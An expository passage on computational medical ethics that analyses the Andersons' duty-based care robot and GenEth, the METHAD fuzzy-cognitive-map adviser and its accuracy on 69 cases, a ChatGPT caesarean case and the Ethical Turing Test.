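- warn: tell her that the robot will notify an overseer if she keeps refusing her medication or doesn't respond;
- notify: contact the overseer after an unsuccessful warning;
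- seek task: return to a position where it can look for something to do.

Anderson and colleagues describe the system both in simulation and on a physical robot. The slides for Anderson, Anderson and Berenz's 2017 talk, *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show the physical robot as a Nao, with a program called Playful between the ethical software and the robot's own software.

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, by Beishui Liao and the Andersons, describes how the robot chooses an action. The robot first reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no perceptions: low battery, fully charged, medication reminder time, reminded, refused medication, no interaction, persistent immobility, engaged, warned and ignored warning. A decision tree converts these perceptions into a score for each action on each of seven duties. The robot then uses the learned principle to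 compare and sort the actions, and carries out the highest-ranked one.

The project's ethicist developed the seven duties with GenEth: honour commitments, maintain readiness, minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. The decision tree comes from examples the ethicist supplied, each pairing a situation with its scores. A great deal of moral judgment therefore goes into the tree before the principle is used to compare actions.

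None of the ten perceptions records what the drug is for. In this model the perceptions alone determine the scores, so the robot would treat refusing a painkiller and refusing insulin identically if everything else matches. With EthEl, by contrast, the doctor specified how much harm a missed dose could do. That information might still affect when a reminder falls due in this model, but not how the robot responds to a refusal.

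### From a reminder to a warning

The 2017 slides give the scores for a moment when the robot should remind the patient. Reminding her scores +1 on honouring commitments, and every other action scores −1. All six actions score 0 on harm, and the two-point lead on commitments is enough to put reminding first.

The 2018 paper covers a later moment, when the robot has reminded the patient and she has refused, but it hasn't warned her yet. Its battery is full. The table lists the actions from left to right in the order the principle ranks them. A positive score for "Harm" or "Immobility" means the action helps to prevent it, and a positive score for "Interaction" means less non-interaction.

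| Duty | Warn | Notify | Seek task | Charge | Engage | Remind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Readiness | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Harm | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Good | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the robot has delivered the reminder, reminding no longer honours a commitment, so it drops from first place to last. This improves on EthEl, which needed a separate rule to stop it from repeating itself.

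The principle has ten clauses. The next table gives the minimum difference on each duty, where "any" means the lowest possible value. The names are only labels for this discussion.

| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large immobility gain | −1 | any | any | −2 | any | any | +2 |
| Small immobility gain | −1 | any | any | −2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
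| Autonomy | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Good | 0 | −3 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near tie | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harm | −1 | any | +1 | −2 | any | any | 0 |
| Commitments | +1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | any | any | 0 |
| Readiness | 0 | +3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm despite immobility | −1 | any | +1 | −1 | any | any | −1 |

Warning beats notifying because the two differ only on autonomy, where warning is one point better. The paper attributes this to the near-tie clause, but the autonomy clause also holds. The harm clause ranks both actions above seeking a task because they are two points better on harm and only two points worse on good. The good clause ranks seeking a task above charging. Charging is two points better on readiness, but the readiness clause requires three, so a fully charged robot doesn't go back to its charger. The near-tie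 clause ranks charging above engaging, and engaging beats reminding because it is one point better on commitments.

The harm clause can favor an action despite any loss of autonomy, but the autonomy clause can't favor one that causes more harm. One point of harm can therefore outweigh the largest possible difference in autonomy, whereas in MedEthEx a fully autonomous refusal prevailed over any amount of harm to the patient. Putting harm first is easier to defend for a robot that can only warn the patient or contact someone than for one that could force her to take a pill. But MedEthEx's health worker couldn't force anyone either, and the Andersons still thought the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal.

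### When the ranking breaks down

At the moment shown in the table, every pair of actions has a clear winner and the order is unique. Anderson and Anderson describe the preference relation as transitive, so they assume that actions can always be sorted this way. If actions tie for first place, they allow the robot to choose any of them. MedEthEx's principle could prefer each of two actions to the other, and the robot's principle can too.

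Suppose that the patient who refused her medication has also stopped moving. Engaging her now scores +1 on preventing immobility, and all the other scores stay the same. (This example and its results do not come from the published work.) Three comparisons matter:

- Warn and engage: warning is preferable under "harm despite immobility", and engaging is preferable under "small immobility gain".
- Notify and engage: each is again preferable to the other, under the same two clauses.
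- Warn and notify: warning is preferable, and notifying is not.

According to *Representation, Justification and Explanation*, there is no ethical justification for choosing between two actions when one clause favours the first and a different clause favours the second. This is sensible for a single pair, but it doesn't produce a ranking. If engaging tied with both warning and notifying, a ranking would also have to tie warning with notifying, even though those two don't tie.

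The result could depend on the sorting routine. A simple routine that started with the order notify, engage, warn and compared only neighbours would leave that order unchanged, since notifying is preferable to engaging and engaging is preferable to warning. The robot would then report the patient to her doctor without warning her first, although the principle favours warning over notifying. From a different starting order, the same routine could have put warning or engaging at the top.

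Different scores would avoid the problem. If every other action scored −1 on immobility, engaging would lead by two points and win outright. The programmers could also have the robot compare each action with all the others, which takes only 15 comparisons for six actions, and discard any action that loses outright. In the example, this would discard notifying and leave a choice between warning the patient and engaging her, which seems about right.

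### Justifying a choice

The Andersons argue for explicit principles mainly on the grounds that a machine can use them to justify its actions. As with MedEthEx, the program can trace a choice to a clause and then to the training cases behind it, which support the choice by analogy. GenEth stores the links between cases, features, duties and clauses in a database and displays them as a graph. An ethicist can click through the graph, or list every case that satisfies a given clause.

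According to *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, the version of the robot that existed in 2018 could not explain why it had taken an action, because much of the necessary knowledge was only implicit in its program. The paper makes that knowledge explicit by treating the decision as a set of competing arguments.

Each action that satisfies at least one duty has an argument in its favour, based on the assumption that the action's scores are acceptable. If one action is preferable to another under a clause, there is an argument against the second. After the patient's refusal, charging, seeking a task, notifying and warning each have an argument in their favour, but reminding and engaging have none because they satisfy no duty. There are arguments against charging, seeking a task and notifying, but none against warning. The arguments that rest on notifying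 or seeking a task fail because warning defeats both actions. The three that rest on warning succeed, and they are enough to reject charging, seeking a task and notifying. The robot can therefore justify the warning and explain why it rejected each alternative. It could explain, for example, that notifying intrudes more on the patient's autonomy than warning and is no better in any other way.

That answer is useful to a nurse, probably more so than a training case. The same method also works for the patient who has stopped moving. Warning and engaging can each be defended against every objection, but notifying can't, because there is no answer to the argument that warning is better.

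Such an explanation is only as good as the scores it relies on. If the nurse wanted to know why seeking a task scored −1 on harm, she wouldn't find the reason in a clause or its source cases. She would have to look at the decision tree and the examples the ethicist used to build it. Even then, some scores are hard to interpret. Reminding the patient to take her medication scores −1 on doing her good, presumably because a robot busy with one task isn't looking for other ways to help.

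The paper extends the method to the robot's perceptions, which the robot had previously accepted as facts. Its example is a robot whose sensors indicate both a low battery and a full one. Two rules conflict: a low battery isn't full, and a full battery isn't low as long as the battery is working normally. If the robot also detects a fault in the battery, the second rule no longer applies, and the robot concludes that the battery is low. A robot could use the same method to judge whether a patient had refused her pill or just hadn't heard the reminder, though someone would have to write the rules for that case.

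### Time and probability

Anderson and Anderson deliberately leave time and probability out of the principle. They call these "meta-features", which affect how much harm or benefit an action involves but aren't ethically relevant in themselves. Other parts of the system should work out the current scores, and the principle should only compare them.

Separating the scores from the principle helps when a decision depends on time. EthEl's scores changed by the hour while its principle stayed the same, so nobody had to ask ethicists separately about doses that were one hour late and two hours late.

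The drawback is that the robot compares its actions only as they stand at that moment. Anderson and Anderson recognised in 2013 that the better of two actions might be able to wait when the other can't. For example, a robot might have to choose between fetching a resident's book and reminding another resident about a drug before she leaves for the afternoon. Even if fetching the book ranked slightly higher, the robot could do that later. Anderson and Anderson left such choices for future research, and the 2018 robot has no score for whether an action can wait.

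Probability is harder to leave out. A drug might prevent a moderate harm that is certain to happen, or a severe harm that has an even chance of happening. If the program multiplied severity by probability, the moderate harm (1) and the even chance of severe harm (half of 2) would get the same score. An ethicist might still think that the robot should notify the overseer only in the second case. GenEth would then report a contradiction, and a wider scale for harm wouldn't help, because the two scores would remain equal. The ethicist would have to withdraw a verdict or name the feature that separates the cases, most obviously risk.

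## Advising on a wider range of hospital cases

GenEth could help ethicists find a principle for each new kind of dilemma, but someone still had to build a separate adviser around each principle. METHAD, short for Medical Ethics Advisor, is a single program for many kinds of hospital case, including those involving children, patients who can no longer decide, and people who ask for treatment that won't help them. A team at the Technical University of Munich built it. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, call it a proof of concept. To their knowledge, only the Andersons and Armen had tried to build an algorithmic adviser for clinical ethics before.

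METHAD assesses one proposed treatment at a time and outputs a number from 0 (strong opposition to starting or continuing the treatment) to 1 (strong support). Unlike MedEthEx, it cannot advise a middle course such as trying again to persuade a patient. If a competent patient refuses a treatment and METHAD outputs 0.9, its advice is to treat him against his will.

### The same three principles

Meier and colleagues began with the three main families of ethical theory, which base the rightness of an act on its consequences, its conformity to a norm, or the character it expresses. Philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on which is right, and hospital ethics committees have to decide cases in the meantime. The theories are also of little help with a particular patient.

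Bioethicists have developed several more practical methods. Casuistry reasons from earlier cases, narrative ethics starts from the patient's story, and principlism uses Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. The team chose principlism because the same few factors come up in every type of case and a programmer can turn them into numbers. The Andersons had relied more on agreement among bioethicists, but a program that covers many kinds of case needs a common vocabulary more than it needs agreement on any one kind.

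Like MedEthEx, METHAD uses beneficence, nonmaleficence and respect for autonomy but leaves out justice. To include it, Meier and colleagues would have had to pick a theory of fair distribution, and no theory has general support. For example, Britain's National Health Service tries to get the most benefit from its budget, while health care in the United States has traditionally left more to individual choice. Even people who agreed on a theory could calculate fairness differently.

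The user therefore has to decide whether a treatment costs too much or whether another patient needs the bed more. Meier and colleagues think such questions matter little in most discussions of individual cases. That seems right for a refused antibiotic, but less so when a family wants intensive care continued after it can no longer help, and METHAD is supposed to advise on those cases too.

### What the user enters

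A case consists of twenty inputs, which the team chose by looking at what ethics committees usually discuss. Medical staff can enter them alone or with the patient. They start with the patient's present health and how his condition would probably develop without the treatment, and then cover each principle:

- **beneficence:** how much the treatment should lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely each improvement is, and whether he would rather have a longer life or a better one;
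- **nonmaleficence:** how much the treatment could shorten his life or make it worse, how likely that is, and how much risk he is willing to take;
- **autonomy:** whether he is an adult, how capable he is of deciding, and, if he can't decide, what other evidence there is of his wishes.

Doctors usually declare a patient either capable or incapable. METHAD adds "marginally capable" and "moderately capable" in between, as an experiment, because people who can't legally decide often still have preferences. If the patient's capacity is impaired, the user enters how well any advance directive (written instructions made while still capable) fits the present decision. If a relative or other surrogate has to decide instead, the user enters how well that person knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows them, the recommendation should depend only on the expected benefit and harm.

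These inputs avoid two problems with MedEthEx's scores. The user enters an effect's size and likelihood separately, and the forecast without treatment provides the baseline for harm and benefit that those scores lacked.

METHAD's test for autonomy is narrower than MedEthEx's, however. Meier and colleagues use a standard definition of capacity, which requires that the patient can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate the medical consequences and reason about the options. MedEthEx also checked for pressure from relatives and for inner constraints such as depression. Its patient with the facial growth might well pass METHAD's test, and his refusal would then count fully.

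### How a fuzzy cognitive map turns inputs into advice

METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map with 21 nodes joined by 54 weighted links. Some nodes hold facts about the case, some represent the principles, and one holds the recommendation. "Fuzzy" means that a node can have any value between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary logic allows only false and true.

A positive link means raising one node raises the other. For example, greater capacity raises the value of the autonomy node. A negative link means raising one node lowers the other. Weights range from −1 to 1, and the size of the weight determines the strength of the effect.

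The program updates every node repeatedly. Felix, Nápoles and colleagues (2017), in *A Review on Methods and Software for Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, give the most common rule:

Aᵢ(t+1) = f( Σⱼ wⱼᵢ × Aⱼ(t) )

Here Aᵢ(t) is the value of node i at step t, and wⱼᵢ is the weight of the link from node j to node i. To update a node, the program multiplies the value of every other node that links to it by the weight of that link and adds the results. It then applies f, an S-shaped function that turns any total into a number between 0 and 1:

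f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(x − h)))

The programmer chooses λ, which sets how steep the curve is, and h, the total at which it reaches 0.5. Meier and colleagues describe the same kind of weighted sum and S-shaped function. The update rule has several variants. In one, a node's own previous value also counts, which helps with nodes that no other node influences.

The program repeats the updates until the values stop changing, but in a map with loops they may never stop. Felix and colleagues explain that the values can instead repeat in a cycle or change without any pattern, and the program then has to stop at an arbitrary step with an answer that may be unreliable. Some maps have more than one stable result, so a slight change in the starting values can lead to a different answer, which would be hard to defend in an ethical adviser.

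### A competent patient refuses, step by step

One of METHAD's example cases is a competent patient who refuses a life-saving treatment. The project's website, *METHAD* (Meier, Hein and colleagues), describes an initial spike in favour of treatment, because the medical benefit is enormous and the risk minimal. The recommendation then turns against treatment once the patient's full capacity takes effect.

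A much smaller map can produce the same pattern. It has two inputs, medical gain and capacity, both fixed at 1. Gain raises beneficence, and beneficence raises "treat", the output. Capacity raises autonomy, autonomy raises a node called "follow the refusal", and that node lowers "treat". Every weight is +1 except the last, which is −1. The curve has λ = 5 and h = 0.5, and every node except the inputs starts at 0. (The weights and results are invented for illustration and are not METHAD's.)

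| Step | Beneficence | Autonomy | Follow the refusal | Treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

At step 2, the total for "treat" is 0.924 − 0.076 = 0.848. The function turns this into 1 / (1 + e^(−1.74)) = 0.85, which is strong support for treatment. At step 3, the refusal has reached its full value, so the total falls to 0.924 − 0.893 = 0.031 and the output drops to 0.09, with no further changes in later steps.

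The spike in the small map occurs only because capacity passes through one more node than gain does before it reaches the output. If the autonomy node lowered "treat" directly, the spike would disappear and the final output would be 0.08 instead of 0.09. The order of events in METHAD's graphs may therefore not reflect the order of the reasons for its advice, even when it resembles a doctor thinking first of the benefit and then of the patient's rights.

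Changing the patient's capacity shows how the map gives graded advice. Suppose METHAD's four levels of capacity have the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the medical gain stays at 1:

| Capacity | Final output |
|---|---|
| Not capable | 0.83 |
| Marginally capable | 0.68 |
| Moderately capable | 0.18 |
| Fully capable | 0.09 |

The biggest drop comes between "marginally" and "moderately", where the curve is steepest. The proof that no fixed weights fit MedEthEx's four training cases applies only to plain weighted sums, so it doesn't rule out a fuzzy cognitive map. In a map, the curve can make the step from partial to full autonomy count for far more than its size on the original scale, and can stop a very large benefit from counting for much more than a large one.

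The small map handles only refusals. In a full map, a patient's capacity has to count in favour of treatment when he asks for it and against treatment when he refuses it, so the map needs nodes that combine his capacity with what he wants.

### Learning the weights from 69 cases

Meier and colleagues had the computer learn the weights instead of having a team of ethicists set them all by hand, so they needed cases with agreed answers. They chose cases of the kind that go to clinical ethics committees. They also considered court judgments and public surveys, but court judgments depend on legal factors that have nothing to do with medical ethics, and surveys can't present enough detail.

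Meier and colleagues took 69 cases from seven published collections, dating from 1989 to 2017, and avoided their own hospital's records to reduce the influence of local habits. The published source often suggested an answer. Where it didn't, the institute's ethicists entered the decision they thought a committee would most likely reach. METHAD is therefore meant to predict what committees advise, and Meier and colleagues acknowledge that such advice isn't objectively right.

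These cases also come from textbooks, whose editors choose ones that illustrate a problem well, so the collection may contain more famous and clear-cut dilemmas than a hospital sees in a year.

A genetic algorithm, a learning method modelled on evolution, set the weights. It starts with a pool of random sets of weights for the map. It runs the training cases through the map with each set and finds the sets whose outputs come closest to the ethicists' answers. It combines those into a new generation, makes occasional random changes, and repeats until the results are good enough or stop improving.

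The team also added variations of the original cases, each with one input changed, so that the algorithm could detect which inputs affected the answer.

Early versions of METHAD erred when competent patients refused very beneficial treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. Their support for treating these patients against their will was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists'. Most training cases with a large benefit and few side effects had a recommendation to treat, and patients usually want such treatments. The training data included too few cases in which autonomy weighed against treatment.

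The miniature map shows how easily this can happen. If the link from "follow the refusal" to "treat" has a weight of −0.2 instead of −1, the final output for the competent patient rises from 0.09 to 0.77. If the ethicists' answer is 0.1, the error on that case is 0.67. But if only one of the 46 training cases is like this, the weak link adds only about 0.014 to the average error. A learning method that minimises the average error may therefore leave the link uncorrected, even though the system would then advise treating a competent man by force.

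Meier and colleagues corrected the problem by adding variations in which autonomy is the deciding factor. MedEthEx could not have made this mistake on a training case, because its clauses had to fit all of them. But the team could correct METHAD only because they already knew the right answer. An equally serious mistake in a rarer kind of case might go unnoticed.

### How often METHAD agreed with the ethicists

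To test METHAD on cases it hadn't learned from, the team divided the 69 cases into three groups with a similar mix of case types. They trained the map on two groups and tested it on the third, repeating this until each group had been the test group once. Because the genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten maps for each split and averaged the results.

The team measured the average distance between METHAD's output and the ethicists' answer, and how often the two were on the same side of 0.5. On training cases, the average error was 0.11 and METHAD agreed with the ethicists 92% of the time. On test cases, the error was 0.23 and agreement fell to 75%. The results varied widely by type of case:

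| Type of case | Cases | Agreement, training | Agreement, test | Average error, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% | 0.18 |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% | 0.17 |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% | 0.22 |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% | 0.23 |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% | 0.25 |
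| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% | 0.32 |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% | 0.30 |

*A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022), a technical companion paper, concludes that the map approximates the ethicists' answers "fairly well". But because there are only two possible verdicts, a program that always gave the more common one would agree with the ethicists at least half the time. METHAD's 75% agreement rate means it disagreed with them on about 17 of the 69 cases when it hadn't trained on those cases.

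METHAD does best on refusal of treatment, which caused the most trouble earlier. The added variations probably account for much of this result, and they show that METHAD can learn the exception once its designers supply enough examples.

The mental health figure is based on three cases, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how METHAD would do with a larger set. The result for futile treatment, only a little better than a coin toss, is more worrying. In these cases a patient or family wants something that medicine can't usefully provide, so the principles conflict more directly than when a patient wants a treatment that will help.

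Meier and colleagues estimate that METHAD would need hundreds of new cases to become more reliable. They describe the 69 existing cases as a test of whether a map could learn to give reasonable recommendations at all. The results of that test are encouraging, because the map used one set of inputs for cases ranging from abortion to the withdrawal of life support.

### Weights compared with clauses

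Meier and colleagues rejected the Andersons' approach for two reasons. They argue that logical rules allow only true or false values, whereas ethical cases need more nuance, and that so many factors interact in clinical cases that the rules would become long and convoluted.

The complaint about nuance is only partly fair to MedEthEx. It gives all-or-nothing answers, but its inputs are graded, so a clause can accept mild harm as sufficient while requiring a loss of benefit to be severe. The complaint about length is stronger, since the Andersons' 2018 robot already needed ten clauses to compare six actions on seven duties.

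But the Andersons kept those lists short by having an interview turn the facts of a case into duty scores, so that the clauses compared only the scores. METHAD uses one network for both steps, and its learning algorithm sets the links from facts to principles and from principles to the recommendation. This saves the programmers from writing an interview for every type of case, but it also makes mistakes harder to locate, because an output that is too high might come from overestimating the benefit or from giving too little weight to autonomy.

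METHAD's single number has one clear advantage over the clauses, which could fail to produce a ranking. Two treatments that METHAD scores at 0.7 and 0.6 always have a definite order.

The number also shows which cases are close, and Meier and colleagues suggest that people look more carefully when the output is borderline. However, an output of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of ethicists would approve or that the advice has a 60% chance of being right. The average error on new cases is 0.23, so an ordinary error could move any output between about 0.27 and 0.73 across the threshold and reverse the advice.

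MedEthEx and METHAD differ most in how their advice can be explained. MedEthEx could show the clause that supported its advice and the training case behind that clause. METHAD can show how the value of each node changed, and an ethicist can inspect any weight and compare it with her own view. Most neural networks allow much less inspection, which was one of the team's main reasons for choosing a fuzzy cognitive map. But a weight can't be traced to a single case, because every training case helped to set all the weights.

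The weights may also be less informative than they look. The genetic algorithm had to learn the weights of 54 links in each map from about 46 original cases, so quite different sets of weights could probably fit the cases equally well. It starts from random guesses and might find a different set each time. An ethicist who saw a strong link from quality of life to beneficence would not know whether the cases required it or whether another run would have made it weak.

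Nápoles (2024) identifies two related problems with fuzzy cognitive maps. The meaning of the weights doesn't match the meaning of the nodes' values very well, and the S-shaped function is chosen arbitrarily and often pushes values towards their limits. In the small map, for example, a weight of +1 from gain to beneficence turns a gain of 1 into a beneficence of 0.92 and a gain of 0 into 0.08, rather than making the two equal, purely because of the chosen curve.

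PhilArchive lists *Implicit Fuzzy Specifications, Inferior to Explicit Balancing* (2022), by DeMarco, Ford and Rose, among the published replies to METHAD. The objection in its title has some force, because a health worker who disagrees with a clause can say which condition she would change, while one who disagrees with METHAD would have to argue about 54 numbers.

The designers could make the weights easier to trust by fixing the direction of each link in advance, so that the algorithm learned only how strong each link should be. If every path from expected benefit to the output were positive, a larger benefit could never make METHAD less favourable to treatment, and ethicists would have fewer unexpected results to check for. MedEthEx had a similar guarantee because its clauses contained only minimums.

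### Chatbots that read the case as written

A METHAD user has to describe a patient's case using twenty numbers and choices. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can take a description in ordinary words. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares METHAD with chatbots built on such models, mainly OpenAI's ChatGPT.

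His main evidence is a single case that Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave to ChatGPT (GPT-4) in 2023. A woman who is 36 weeks pregnant is in labour, and her obstetrician thinks she needs a caesarean section because of a complication that could endanger her and the baby. She refuses and insists on a vaginal delivery.

ChatGPT organised its answer around the same four principles, with a paragraph on each. Rahimzadeh and colleagues thought it handled beneficence and justice well, and Meier agrees. But he found serious mistakes in the other two paragraphs. ChatGPT repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. Its answer also implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake alone was ethically equivalent to overriding it to protect the baby as well. Meier thinks that only the danger to the baby could justify overriding her.

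Confusing the patient's wishes with the doctor's recommendation is plainly an error. The charge about equivalence depends more on Meier's own ethics. Many obstetricians and ethicists would let a competent woman's refusal stand in both situations, so they would reach the same answer in each. A good adviser should still explain why the baby makes the decision harder.

METHAD would also have trouble with this woman's case, because the inputs that Meier and colleagues describe concern the patient's own life, health and wishes, and none records a danger to someone else. ChatGPT at least discussed the baby, because the description mentioned the baby.

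Meier notes that both systems had difficulty with refusals by competent patients, despite their very different designs. METHAD had difficulty because it had too few training cases. He doesn't establish why ChatGPT did, and one answer from one model would not be enough to find out. He also cautions that one chatbot's faults may not appear in other chatbots or in its successors. The 2023 test is therefore a poor guide to the chatbots of 2026.

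Meier's more general comparison of chatbots with METHAD may stay relevant for longer. A chatbot can explain its advice in words, which METHAD can't, but Meier cites research showing that such explanations don't necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. Chatbots may also invent facts that sound convincing, and companies often restrict them from giving definite ethical advice. In the caesarean case, ChatGPT listed considerations but declined to recommend a course of action, whereas METHAD always outputs a number.

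Refusing to give a verdict is a company's choice, however, and could change with the next version. Meier accepts that a language model could technically give definite answers, and that these might match majority opinion on many issues, but he objects that moral reasons would not have caused those answers. METHAD has a similar weakness, since a genetic algorithm adjusted its weights until the outputs matched other people's verdicts. Unlike with a language model, though, METHAD's designers named its nodes after moral considerations and can check how each one affects the result.

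Comparing METHAD and a chatbot numerically seems less difficult than Meier suggests. He thinks it is difficult because their inputs and outputs differ, but a researcher could give a chatbot each of the 69 cases in words, ask for a number from 0 to 1, and measure the average error and agreement exactly as the team did for METHAD. The harder problem is that the cases come from published books, so the chatbot's training data may include both the cases and the recommended answers. A fair test would need unpublished cases and verdicts from several ethicists working independently.

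Explicit duties would still have some use even if a chatbot did much better than 75%. Meier's ideal adviser would combine a precise verdict with a justification in words, and a language model and a duty-based system could provide these together. The language model could read the notes and propose METHAD's inputs or MedEthEx's scores. The health worker could correct them, and a map or a set of clauses could then produce the recommendation. If the model had confused the woman's wishes with her doctor's, the form would list her as wanting a caesarean. Her midwife would notice that mistake at once on the form, but might miss it in a long, fluent essay.

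The form would still leave out the baby. The language model could also help by reporting anything in the notes that seemed important but wasn't covered by the inputs. Ethicists could then decide whether to add a duty, as they can with GenEth.

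## Testing the systems against ethicists and the public

METHAD's designers compared its output with verdicts from books and from their own institute's ethicists. Eight years earlier, Anderson and Anderson had tested GenEth's principles by putting questions to five ethicists. They call their method the Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. An ethicist and the program each choose an action in the same dilemma, and the experimenters count the matches. The program passes if "a significant number" of its answers match, though Anderson and Anderson don't say how many that is.

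The Andersons credit a 2000 paper by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser as the inspiration for their test. That paper proposed a comparative test in which a judge reads descriptions of what a human and a machine did, without knowing which is which, and decides which acted less morally. The machine passes if the judge doesn't pick it more often than the human, so it could pass by behaving better than people do. In the Andersons' version, the ethicist's answer is the standard, so a program can at best match it.

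### What the 88% consists of

The 2014 test had 28 questions from four domains: medication reminding, treatment reconsideration (MedEthEx's dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. All five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's.

One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. The other four agreed on 25, 25, 24 and 21, or about 85% of their 112 answers combined. Anderson and Anderson expected their colleague to agree on the training cases but found the agreement on new cases reassuring. That agreement is only mildly reassuring, because someone who helped develop the principles will probably extend them to new cases in much the same way as the program.

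Anderson and Anderson also report that a majority never disagreed with the program. All five ethicists sided with it on 17 questions, and most of them did on the other 11. Those 11 questions drew 17 dissenting answers between them, and none drew more than two, so six questions must have drawn two dissents and five must have drawn one. The project's ethicist never dissented, which means the four outside ethicists divided as follows. (This breakdown is not in the paper, but it follows from the totals.)

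| Outside ethicists who agreed with the program | Questions |
|---|---|
| All four | 17 |
| Three | 5 |
| Two | 6 |

On six questions, more than a fifth of the test, the outside ethicists split evenly and the project's own ethicist supplied the majority.

The program never sided with a minority of the four ethicists, so no other set of answers to these questions could have matched theirs more than 95 times, or 85%. The ethicists agreed with the program more often than with one another, since two of them picked at random would have given the same answer to about 77% of the questions. Anderson and Anderson give no baseline for chance, but with two options a coin toss would match half the answers on average.

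That leaves no room for improvement, although Anderson and Anderson wanted to use the number of matches to show a system improving over time. They thought they could raise the score by rewording the questions to reflect the ethical features more pointedly. This might clear up some misunderstandings, but it would also direct the ethicists towards the features the program already counts and away from anything it leaves out.

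### Old cases and new ones

Seventeen of the 28 questions were training cases, so the program was bound to repeat the verdicts it had learned. Asking outsiders about those cases is still useful for checking whether other experts share the verdicts, but it doesn't test how well the program handles cases it hasn't seen, which matters more to anyone relying on it. METHAD, for example, agreed with its ethicists much less often on unseen cases.

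Anderson and Anderson's 88% combines the two kinds of question. Based on the totals alone, the outside ethicists' agreement on the 11 new questions could be anywhere from 61% to 100%, depending on how many of the disagreements were about those questions. Eleven questions are also very few. A program that was wrong about nearly one case in four would still have a 5% chance of getting all 11 right.

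Somebody also has to score a new case before the program can answer it, and the score can change the answer. One new question concerned a driver who is mildly exceeding the speed limit. In the training cases, driving far too fast scores −2 on the duty to keep within the limit, and speeding to get a passenger to hospital scores −1. GenEth's published principle has the car take over if mild speeding scores −1 and taking control scores +1, but it would leave the driver in control if the team treated mild speeding as no violation.

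The ethicists read a written description, while the program gets numbers, so whether their answers match depends partly on who converted the words into numbers. When a patient refuses treatment, the conversion includes judging whether the refusal is fully autonomous, and this kind of test doesn't check how well health workers make that judgment.

### Why the refusal cases drew the most dissent

Treatment reconsideration was the most contested of the four domains. Anderson and Anderson attribute this to its ethical sensitivity, and add that a machine is less likely to work on its own there. They consider the other three domains better suited to autonomous systems, and see the clearer consensus they found there as a good sign for those systems.

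The explanation is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the earlier work. The team had started with biomedical ethics partly because its experts tend to agree, and a few questions about cars and rescues can't refute that. But the learned principle that EthEl reused for its reminders came from the dilemma on which these ethicists agreed least.

The format may account for some of the dissent. An ethicist reading a short description of a patient has to guess how well the patient understands his situation and how firmly he has made up his mind, and two ethicists with identical views about autonomy could guess differently. The ethicists' reasons would have helped show whether this happened. Anderson and Anderson hope that GenEth can pinpoint such disputes, but they don't report applying it to these 17 answers.

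Their main reply to worries about disagreement is that machines acting alone should leave disputed cases to people, a limit they had already proposed. They also expect such cases to be fairly rare, because people agree more easily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

That limit needs a definition of disagreement, and theirs seems too generous. They describe the majority on all 28 questions as a consensus, although the outside ethicists split two to two on six of them. The machine would have to leave those six questions to a person if consensus allowed no more than one dissent among the outsiders, and 11 questions if it required unanimity. Either rule would work for a care robot, which can contact an overseer, but the rule should be set before anyone looks at the answers.

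### What a matching answer leaves out

Two ethicists can choose the same action for different reasons. One might accept a patient's refusal because the patient has a right to decide, and another because further pressure would only make him more resistant. Their answers would differ in a case where gentle pressure was likely to work. The test compares only verdicts, so it misses this difference in reasoning, which matters because the systems are meant to justify what they do.

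Allowing only two answers also hides some disagreements, since an ethicist who would only correct a patient's false belief still has to pick "accept" or "try again". No patients answered the questions, even though the questions are about them.

Giving the standard answer is also less impressive than it used to be. The Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar* describes giving an AI program a case in which a patient refuses a low-risk, high-benefit intervention. Within seconds the program identified the conflicting principles, discussed the arguments for each, and recommended respecting the refusal if the patient was able to make decisions. MedEthEx needed an interview, a scoring scheme and several training cases to give much the same advice about a fully autonomous refusal.

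The essay proposes a harder Turing test for bioethics scholarship, and a central question in it is whether an AI system can see the world as needing revision. A robot that brings pills doesn't need that ability, but a modest version of the test would be useful. A tester could include cases that the system's duties don't cover, such as a refusal that endangers someone else, and check whether the system reports the gap or gives a confident answer anyway.

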